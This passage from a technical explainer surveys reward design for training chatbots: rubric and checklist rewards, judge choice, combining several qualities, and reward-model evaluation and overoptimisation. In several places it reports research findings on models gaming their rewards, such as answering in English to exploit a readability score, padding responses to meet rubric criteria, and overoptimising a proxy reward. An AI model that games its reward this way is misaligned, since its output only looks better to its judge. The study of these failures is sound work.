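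*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison because it uses one judge and nearly the same instructions with and without criteria. The researchers made checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each request. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each response from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Because language models are poor at checks such as whether a text contains the letter R three times, the judge also wrote a small program for those items. The program's score, either 0 or 100, counted as much as the judge's average.

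The researchers used the weighted average over all items to choose the better response in each pair. They kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one item and trained on them with DPO. They used the scores only to build preference pairs, not as a reward for an online algorithm. The table gives results on two tests of instruction following. IFEval uses programs to check requirements such as format, while InFoBench has more open-ended requirements.

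| How the pairs were labelled | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Training on the judge's labels improved the model when the judge used a checklist and made it slightly worse otherwise, which is good evidence that the criteria themselves help. The evidence for the title's claim that checklists beat reward models is weaker. The checklist method led ArmoRM by only 0.6 points on InFoBench, which resembles the training signal because it scores responses by the share of listed requirements they meet. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, another reward model called Skywork beat the checklists by a wide margin. Still, the checklist method seems consistent, since it was the only one in the study to improve results on all five benchmarks.

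### Who should write the criteria?

In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, model-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as physicians' rubrics. Without reference answers, scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%, depending on which model wrote the rubric. Such a rubric contains only information the model already had. A reference answer adds knowledge but can also introduce errors. If 150 mEq were the wrong dose, the rubric would reward every response that recommended it.

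Weighting the criteria by importance did not raise the score. The full rubric gave 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without the importance labels and 34.9% with the essential criteria alone. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a response will make. The wording of the pitfalls may also be a cause. Gunjal and colleagues write that meeting a pitfall criterion is always good, as in "avoids misinformation", and the explicit method gives these criteria a positive weight. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a judge that took it literally would award points for leaving out a warning.

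To find realistic pitfalls for the checklists, the researchers used actual mistakes. Four Qwen models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters first answered each request. The 72-billion-parameter model then read the answers and listed ways a response could fail, rating the importance of each from 0 to 100. In a manual check of 50 requests, the researchers preferred these checklists in 56% of cases and checklists written from the request alone in 38%. They also had to add a general requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, because early models had learned to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer.

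Experts need a lot of time to write criteria for each prompt. HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) therefore distilled HealthBench's criteria for health-data tasks, such as rewriting clinical notes, into a list of 29 that developers can reuse. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts revised the groups. Each group became one general criterion, for example that a response should not invent clinical information. Two experts needed several weeks to validate the list.

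Most of the 29 criteria don't apply to a given prompt, and applying some of them anyway would do harm. One asks for a combination of therapies, which is wrong for many patients. A language model therefore rates each criterion's relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5, and the system keeps those rated above a threshold, which leaves about 11 or 12 criteria on average. The reward is the simple average of the marks on these criteria, where a desirable feature scores +1, an undesirable one −1, and anything else 0. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on the health-data tasks with selected criteria, but only 0.051 with all 29.

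Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO and evaluated them against the physicians' original criteria. The reusable criteria did better than one or five general criteria and better than rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and nearly as well as the physicians' own rubrics. In one example, a user asked for a note about a child's ear infection in a standard clinical format. The original Qwen3-32B added a bulging eardrum that nobody had reported and suggested painkillers that nobody had prescribed, while the trained model used only the facts it was given.

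The criteria for the test conversations seem to have also gone into the 29 shared criteria, which would make the evaluation less independent than it looks. The health-data tasks comprise 477 conversations with about 10.5 criteria each, or roughly 5,000 in total, and the researchers sorted about that many criteria into groups. A better test is CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark with different tasks and criteria, on which Health-SCORE came first for both model sizes. Together with the weak results of the four predefined criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards*, this suggests that shared criteria can work if they are specific to the field and a person or model selects them for each prompt.

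### Does the judge have to be stronger than the model?

Rubrics break a hard judgement into easier ones, so they should help weak judges most, but their benefit does not simply shrink as judges grow. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same policy with four different judges, each with and without rubrics. Rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with the smallest judge, which had 7 billion parameters, and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o mini. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the difference was only 0.1 points.

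Ye, Yue and colleagues let the policy grade its own responses. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations, using rubrics in which physicians had defined what counted as a good response. The current version of the policy judged each of four responses to a prompt against about 11 criteria, deciding separately whether the response met each one. The reward was the points earned, including negative points for faults, divided by the positive points available and limited to the range from 0 to 1.

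They tested the results on HealthBench Hard, 1,000 difficult conversations outside the training set, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model | Score on HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.147 |
| Trained, with a frozen Qwen3-32B as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained, judging itself | 0.486 |
| Trained, judging itself with more random sampling | 0.500 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 0.462 |

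The comparison with GPT-5 favours the trained model, whose training used 4,000 conversations from the same benchmark. Comparing the frozen judge with the policy judging itself is more useful. Self-judging was at least as good, halved the time spent on rewards, and needed 32 processors instead of 64, since the separate judge had used the other 32.

Qwen3-32B was too generous when judging itself. It gave its own untrained responses an average of 0.288, nearly twice GPT-4.1's 0.147. Ye, Yue and colleagues found that weaker judges generally gave higher scores. Under GRPO, scoring errors do harm only when they favour some responses over others. The researchers used HealthBench's collection of physicians' decisions to check whether the model's judging ability had declined. After training with the frozen judge, the model agreed with the physicians slightly more than before (0.675 against 0.670,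 compared with 0.709 for GPT-4.1).

Training also made the responses much longer, until they reached the maximum length. Scores rose most for completeness and for taking account of context, while communication quality fell because the responses became less concise and harder to read. Longer responses have more chances to meet criteria that require particular content. The rubrics included communication, but its weight in the total was too small to prevent the decline.

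### Scoring responses together

So far the judge has scored one response at a time. For qualities such as wit or staying in character, the difference between a 0.7 and a 0.8 is hard to define, and the same response may get different scores on different attempts. GRPO magnifies this noise, as it does a reward model's small errors. If four equally good responses get 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and, by chance, 0.7, the last one gets an advantage of −1.73.

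Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, tried to reduce such errors in role-play dialogue, where a chatbot speaks as a fictional or historical character. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads all the responses to a prompt together with the evaluation criteria and returns a score for each:

(r₁, …, r_G) = Judge(y₁, …, y_G | criteria)

A response's reward now depends on which others are in the group. This suits GRPO, which uses only reward differences within the group. The researchers subtract a penalty from the rewards of overlong responses, then limit rewards to the range from 0 to 1. The algorithm is otherwise the same as GRPO, with 16 responses per prompt.

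In a test of the judging itself, people and language models scored five responses to each of 50 dialogues. Scoring the five responses together raised the correlation with human scores by a relative 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B. The judge in training, however, had to compare 16 responses at a time.

The gains in the trained chatbots were much smaller. The table gives average scores on two role-play benchmarks, both on five-point scales.

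| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | Separate scoring | Joint scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterEval | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CharacterBench | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CharacterEval | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CharacterBench | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
| Llama 3 8B | CharacterEval | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | CharacterBench | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.36 |

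Joint scoring always beat separate scoring, but on CharacterEval two of the three models trained with it scored the same as before training. Three graduate students also compared 50 pairs of longer conversations. They preferred the chatbot trained with joint scoring, but by a smaller margin than a language-model judge did, and they agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.473).

Joint scoring also helped when the researchers used the scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. On CharacterEval, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.29 with separate scoring and 3.47 with joint scoring. With rejection sampling, which only trains the model to imitate the top response, joint scoring helped Qwen slightly and made Llama slightly worse.

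### Would another judge find the same gain?

If the same judge supplies the reward and measures the result, a higher score may mean that the responses are better or only that they suit that judge better. Researchers can check which is true by using a second judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on a small training run, and their results show that much depends on the details.

They used 402 prompts with complicated instructions, each with about seven criteria written by experts. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 of the prompts and kept 81 for validation. Gemini 3 Flash graded the responses against the criteria, at a total cost of about $12. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 and 0.698 in the last two. The validation score rose from 0.756 before training to a peak of 0.795 halfway through, then fell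 to 0.629 near the end.

The researchers reported the best-scoring of ten checkpoints, which they had picked using the same 81 prompts, so some of its lead could be luck. Gemini had also done all the judging. As a check, the original model and the selected one wrote new responses to the 81 prompts, and GPT-5.4 mini graded them.

| | Gemini 3 Flash, original responses | GPT-5.4 mini, new responses |
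|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Score of the selected model | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Gain | +0.039 | +0.023 |
| p-value | 0.032 | 0.243 |
| Responses meeting every criterion | 21 → 30 | 25 → 26 |

With the second judge, the gain shrank by about 40% and was no longer statistically significant. The trained model did better on 25 prompts, worse on 18 and the same on 38. The gain may still be real, since 81 prompts are too few to detect a small improvement reliably. But the responses changed along with the judge, so the check can't show how much of the first result depended on Gemini, and Rao and Callison-Burch call it inconclusive for this reason. If GPT-5.4 mini had marked the original responses, any difference in the gain would have come from the judges alone. Having Gemini mark the new responses as well would have shown how much the scores vary between sets of responses.

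Yang and colleagues had two judges mark the same responses, but in a test of prompting rather than training. They added the relevant criteria to GPT-5's prompt and compared its responses with those it gave without them. The gain was largest on awareness of context, where the score rose from 0.225 to 0.497 according to GPT-4.1 and from 0.223 to 0.491 according to o3. The result therefore doesn't depend on which of these two judges did the marking. However, both judges come from OpenAI, as does GPT-5, and models from one developer may share preferences. Both also applied the same rubric, so neither could have taken off points for a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

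## How are several qualities combined into one number?

A training algorithm needs a single reward for each response, but developers usually want a chatbot to have several qualities, such as accuracy, a pleasant tone and a reasonable length. Most developers score each quality separately and take a weighted sum. The seven-part reward built on users' laughter and sentiment is a weighted sum, and so is the total mark on most rubrics.

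### What a weighted sum hides

Very different responses can have the same sum. Suppose two replies to the student's question get marks from 0 to 1 for accuracy and tone, with equal weights. One gets 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for tone, and the other gets 0.6 for both. Each totals 1.2, so the algorithm treats them as equally good, even if the developer thinks a rude reply is useless. Different weights would separate these two replies, but other pairs would then tie.

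How much each quality counts depends on the spread of its scores as well as its weight. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that in large groups, if the components are uncorrelated, each component's correlation with the GRPO advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. Suppose accuracy and tone scores are uncorrelated, each has a weight of 1, and their standard deviations among the responses to a prompt are 3 and 0.3. The total then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 0.3²) ≈ 3.015, so accuracy has a correlation of 0.995 with the advantage and tone has a correlation of 0.10. Even with weights of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for tone, the correlations are 0.93 and 0.37. A large spread may be mostly noise, in which case the least reliable score has the most influence.

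Ichihara and colleagues showed the effect by training small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy, and the other, which varied more, measured readability. When Llama 3.2 3B was trained with GRPO on the sum of the two rewards, it learned to answer in simple English. One answer scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 69% of the trained model's answers were not in Chinese, compared with 15% before training.

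### Normalising each quality separately

The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is to normalise each component within the group before adding them up:

A = Σ w_k · (r_k − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)

Here r_k is the response's score on quality k, and w_k is the weight of that quality. Ichihara and colleagues set all the weights to 1. With these weights, if the K components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. With separate normalisation, only 6% of the answers in the Chinese experiment were in the wrong language. Adding a large penalty for wrong-language answers to GRPO also worked. GPT-4o mini preferred the resulting model's translations to the original model's in 71.5% of cases, compared with 74.0% for separate normalisation. Much of the original failure therefore came from a readability score that did not penalise English.

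*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and then normalises the result across the whole batch. Normalising each criterion separately is meant to keep information that GRPO loses. Suppose a group contains two responses, scored on two yes-or-no criteria, and one response meets neither. GRPO gives the other response an advantage of +1 whether it meets one criterion or both. With separate normalisation, its advantage before the batch step is +1 for meeting one criterion and +2 for meeting both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves more generally that adding the scores before normalising gives the same signal to all combinations of scores with the same weighted sum.

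Separate normalisation can break the tie between the two replies to the student, but arbitrarily. If a third reply in the group gets 0.3 for both qualities, the balanced reply has an advantage of 1.41 and the accurate but rude one has 0.52. If the third reply instead gets 0.6 for accuracy and 0 for tone, the two advantages swap. Which reply gets the higher advantage depends on which quality happened to vary less in the group, not on a deliberate choice about which quality matters more.

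Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, maths and code. In one test, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer correctly within a length limit. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it got 29.4% right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training, the model got 29.8% right, but 91.5% of its answers were too long, compared with 6.5% after GDPO.

Results on chat are less impressive. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with many methods and averaged each method's results on four chat benchmarks. GDPO scored 55.6 and GRPO 54.8, and with an older Qwen model both scored 38.3. The comparison is inexact because the GRPO run used one overall score from the judge. Ichihara and colleagues also trained two chatbots on a reward model that favours long answers and a second reward for matching a reference length. With separate normalisation, both rewards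 barely changed. The researchers consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but it also means that training achieved very little.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that normalising each reward separately still weights them implicitly, so conflicting rewards can still interfere. The best balance between rewards may also change during training. *SAW* (2026) adapts the weights as it trains, because some rewards stop improving long before others. In its tool-use example, the correctness score levelled off early while the format score was still changing.

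### Making one quality a precondition

Lowering a weight may not have the intended effect if one quality is much easier to achieve than another. In the maths experiments by Liu, Dong and colleagues, models quickly learned to keep answers short, and accuracy dropped at first. The researchers then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. The share of overlong answers barely changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

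A gate sets the priority more directly. The easier reward r_k counts only when the more important one, r_l, reaches a threshold t:

r_k′ = r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Without a gate, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both score 1. With correctness as the gate, the wrong answer scores 0, the long correct answer 1 and the short correct answer 2. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Han and colleagues also propose a gate, counting a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is high.

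Gates work best when the precondition is easy to check. If a judge wrongly decides that an email is dishonest, a gate on honesty removes the reward for the email's other qualities. And if the policy almost never passes the gate, it learns almost nothing about those qualities.

### Diminishing returns

A developer can also limit how much a response gains from being very good at one thing. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) define a response as good on some quality if people would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), and the new reward is its logarithm:

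u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The transformed reward u rises almost as fast as the raw reward r when r is well below the reference, and levels off near 0 when r is well above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Readers would hardly notice the difference. At β = 1, optimising r multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while optimising u multiplies it by 1.01.

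Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the sum of the transformed rewards is the log-probability that a response is good on every quality, if people judge each quality independently. If the marks of the two replies to the student were such probabilities, the balanced reply would score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the other would score 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small Google model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They compared the transformed rewards with a weighted sum of the raw ones, trying nine weights for the sum and reporting the best. The transformed rewards did better, especially when the policy had moved far from the reference model. The test favoured them somewhat, because a response won only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, which is what the transform was designed to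 achieve. The evaluator, a larger reward model, was also trained on the same preference data. The training runs on a single quality give more independent evidence. In those runs, the transform reduced two known tricks for raising the score: writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

The transform has no weights, so the choice of reference responses sets the priorities. A low reference makes a quality easy to satisfy, so training concentrates on the others. In the tests on harmlessness alone, the reference was a stock refusal. In the combined training, the reference for helpfulness was the estimated 75th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt. The researchers concede their choices were probably not the best.

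### Two newer ways to add up a rubric

Rubrics with many yes-or-no marks produce many ties. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing, where a wrong answer to an easy question can reveal more about a student than a wrong answer to a hard one. Each criterion j has a difficulty b_j and a discrimination a_j, which is how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality z meets the criterion with probability

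P(meets j) = Φ(a_j(z − b_j))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the z that best fits all the marks, given a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero. A small network predicts a_j and b_j from the text of the prompt and criterion, and the researchers keep updating it during training.

Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and the prior is standard normal. A response that fails only the hardest criterion gets a reward of about 0.34, and one that fails only the easiest gets about 0.25. A plain sum would give each response two out of three.

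Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts with rubrics. The average share of criteria met rose from 71.0% to 73.4% with GRPO on the usual weighted sum, and to 75.1% with the new reward. This 1.7-point gain is notable because the measure is close to what the weighted sum rewards. But with two other models, the difference from GRPO was −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each result comes from one training run. The reduction in marking may prove more useful, since the method came within 0.1 points of GRPO with full marking when only the most informative half of the criteria were marked.

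The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which may not be true of a rubric that asks for both completeness and brevity. Difficulty and discrimination also don't measure how important a criterion is, so a criterion about a dangerous drug interaction gets no extra weight for the harm it prevents.

Shen and colleagues keep the criteria separate for longer. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and a judge compares all 28 pairs on each criterion. This gives every response a profile of win rates, one per criterion. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the responses clearly and does not duplicate another criterion, and the researchers combine this weight with one set in advance. They then take the best and worst weighted result on each criterion to form an ideal profile and its opposite. The reward depends on the distance to each:

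reward = D_worst / (D_best + D_worst)

If the ideal were 1 on both qualities and the opposite 0 on both, the balanced reply to the student would score 0.60 and the uneven one 0.57. For weak replies, the uneven one would score higher. A reply with 0.7 on one quality and 0.1 on the other would score 0.43, while one with 0.4 on both would score 0.40.

The table gives average scores on the four chat benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, with the number of judge calls per group of eight responses.

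| Reward | Average score | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response (DAPO) | 56.1 | 8 |
| Best competing method that compares pairs | 61.8 | 28 |
| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call | 62.2 | 28 |
| MatrixReward, one criterion per call | 63.0 | 112 |

When Shen and colleagues averaged the win rates with the same weights instead of using the distance formula, the score was 59.8, so the formula seems to matter. Most of MatrixReward's lead over DAPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 85.4 against DAPO's 68.2. On WritingBench the gap was only two points. The same Qwen model judged the responses in training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

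### What happens when only factual support counts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, show how much the choice of components can matter. They trained two models with GRPO to write long factual answers, and within each model they varied only the reward. The support reward G is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The coverage reward C uses a checklist of required and optional points for each question. Optional points count only once the answer covers all the required ones:

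C = 0.8 × (share of required points covered), until all are covered

C = 0.8 + 0.2 × (share of optional points covered), after that

An answer with four of five required points and every optional one scores 0.64, while one with all five required points and no optional ones scores 0.8. A third component, R, is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the untrained model's answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Support and coverage are averages over four factuality tests. The last column is the win rate on creative-writing prompts, which are unlike those tests.

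| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| G | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| C | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers left out more of what the questions called for. Shorter answers account for part of the gain. If each claim had a 93% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with 12 claims would be fully supported 42% of the time and one with 25 claims 16% of the time. The drop in length and coverage was larger for the other model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6 and its coverage from 0.364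 to 0.163. In early runs its answers shrank so fast that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

Adding the checklist restored the lost coverage in both models and kept support above its starting level. In the Llama model, the equal mix of G and C raised coverage to 0.457, with support only slightly lower than with G alone (49.9% against 51.2%). The checklist did not fully restore creative writing scores, which rose above their starting level in each model only when R was also included. The creative writing test, like R, asks a judge to choose between two answers, and this similarity may partly explain why R helped.

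Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that a reward should not require every sentence to be supported before it gives credit for coverage, since one unsupported sentence would then cancel the credit for an otherwise complete answer. This is plausible, but none of the five rewards they compare has that requirement.

### Who sets the weights?

In published research, the reward's designers usually choose the weights, often with little explanation, as with the mix of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the factuality study. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues based the weights for their baseline on evaluation results. In *MatrixReward*, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gives each criterion an importance from 1 to 3 when it writes the rubric. Ichihara and colleagues warn that their equal weights can be unsuitable when one quality, such as safety, matters more than another, such as style, or when one reward model is less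 reliable.

Companies seldom publish the weights they give different rewards when training chatbots. Meta's figures for its experiment with hearts are an exception. OpenAI blamed the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update partly on a weakened primary reward, but it did not publish the weights before or after the change. The weights alone would not have shown how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings counted, because that also depends on how widely each reward varied and whether OpenAI normalised the rewards before adding them.

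## Does a reward stay accurate once a model is trained against it?

Developers want to know whether a reward is accurate before training a model against it. The usual test has the reward model score responses of known quality and counts how often the better one gets the higher score. But the test uses a fixed set of responses, while training keeps changing the responses the reward has to score.

### Testing a reward model before use

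*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five groups of prompts cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Prompts in a sixth group have several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. On these, a good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores. The best reward model in the paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

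The researchers then checked whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is. They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from one chatbot. The correlation between a reward model's test score and the chatbot's average result on seven benchmarks was 0.87. Next they trained the same chatbot by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The test scores predicted the results of this training much less well. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, raising the chatbot's average on nine benchmarks from 54.1 to around 60. Some of the top scorers did worse because they were built on a different starting model from the chatbot's or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

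Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to compare chatbots trained with different reward models. They had nine popular reward models label preference pairs, and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of labels with DPO. They then put the nine chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and collected 12,190 votes. The best of the nine scored 38 points above the original Llama, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of votes against it. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error.

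Among these nine reward models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench tended to go with worse chatbots. The best predictor of chatbot quality was how often a reward model agreed with individual human choices, with a correlation of 0.77. How accurately it ranked 20 well-known chatbots predicted almost nothing. Accuracy on a reward model's weakest kinds of prompt predicted slightly better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit any weak area. The highest correlations are probably partly due to luck, because the researchers compared many metrics on only nine chatbots.

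### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but training also depends on the gaps between their scores. Suppose the policy has three possible replies to the student's question. The polite one is best, the curt one second and gibberish last. Two reward models score them from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Probability under the policy | Reward model A | Reward model B |
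|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Curt | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while Model B wrongly scores gibberish above the curt reply. In REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline, the expected push towards a reply is its probability times its advantage. The average reward is 0.974 under A, so the push towards the polite reply is 0.20 × 0.026 ≈ 0.005. Under B the average is 0.205 and the push is 0.20 × 0.795 ≈ 0.16, about 30 times as strong. A's push is weak because nearly all of its reward range separates gibberish from the other two replies, and the policy almost never writes gibberish. B's error does little harm, because once the polite reply is common, the average reward exceeds 0.5 and training pushes gibberish down as well.

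In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the responses that the policy itself writes. They prove a lower bound on the time policy-gradient training needs to raise either the reward or the true quality by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value makes the bound ten times larger.

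In their experiments, the reward model ArmoRM stood in for true quality. The researchers compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward with a variance of 0.111. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. They then used RLOO to train a small open model, Pythia-2.8B, on each reward. The perfectly accurate reward raised true quality more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first two epochs, an ordinary reward model even worked better than ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, the gains from ordinary reward models levelled off sooner and could turn into losses.

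Across these reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one epoch. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The exact figures mean little, because there were only a handful of reward models and the researchers had built one to be accurate but slow to train against. The mechanism is better established because it follows from the mathematics of the update.

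Accuracy on other models' responses can also be misleading. The reward model trained on none of the policy's responses was right on 76% of pairs from a public dataset, but on only 59% of pairs the policy had written. Reward variance likewise depends on the policy, and Razin and colleagues found that different starting models improved most with different reward models. This may partly explain why top-scoring reward models on RewardBench 2 did poorly with a chatbot of another lineage.

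GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which partly avoids the problem of small gaps but also magnifies errors. If a group contains only polite and curt replies, models A and B produce the same advantages.

### The overoptimisation curves

A chatbot can also learn quickly from its reward and still get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the decline sets in.

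Testing this with people would have taken a great many ratings, so the researchers simulated the people. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true quality of a response, and called it the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold reward as better, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward peaked and then fell.

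Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the policy from its starting point. The gain in gold reward followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality first improves, and β how strongly the gains shrink with distance. The values differ between the two methods and between proxies. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.)

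To use the first formula, one needs the KL divergence of best-of-N. Rank everything the reference model might write by proxy reward, and let u be the share of responses that a given response beats. Best-of-N returns that response N·u^(N−1) times as often as the reference model does, because any of the N samples could be the winner and the other N − 1 must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the responses that best-of-N returns gives

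KL = log N − (N−1)/N

For N = 16 the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84, so d is about 1.35. For N = 60,000 it is only about 10.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which requires an N of about 1,400. Best-of-16 reaches a gain of 0.99, nearly 80% of the maximum.

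For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain peaks at βd. The gain falls to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance, so it declines more slowly relative to the position of the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested its prediction at N = 60,000, so there is evidence that it holds beyond the data used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so a higher peak in gold reward. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

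PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so comparing the two at equal KL is unfair to PPO. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, PPO also reached a higher peak than best-of-N.

For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must grow as training changes the policy. Gao and colleagues think this happens because the policy starts producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error alone does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response with a proxy score two points above average then has an expected gold reward one point above average, so the proxy overstates the gain, but a higher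 score still predicts better quality.

A simulated gold standard leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people want, which the researchers call the main limitation of their work. Its labels also contain no disagreement. The gold model is a network fitted to human choices, with the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. If both overrate long answers, extra length will raise the simulated quality score. For real readers, quality could start to decline earlier than the curves suggest.

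### How far more data moves the peak

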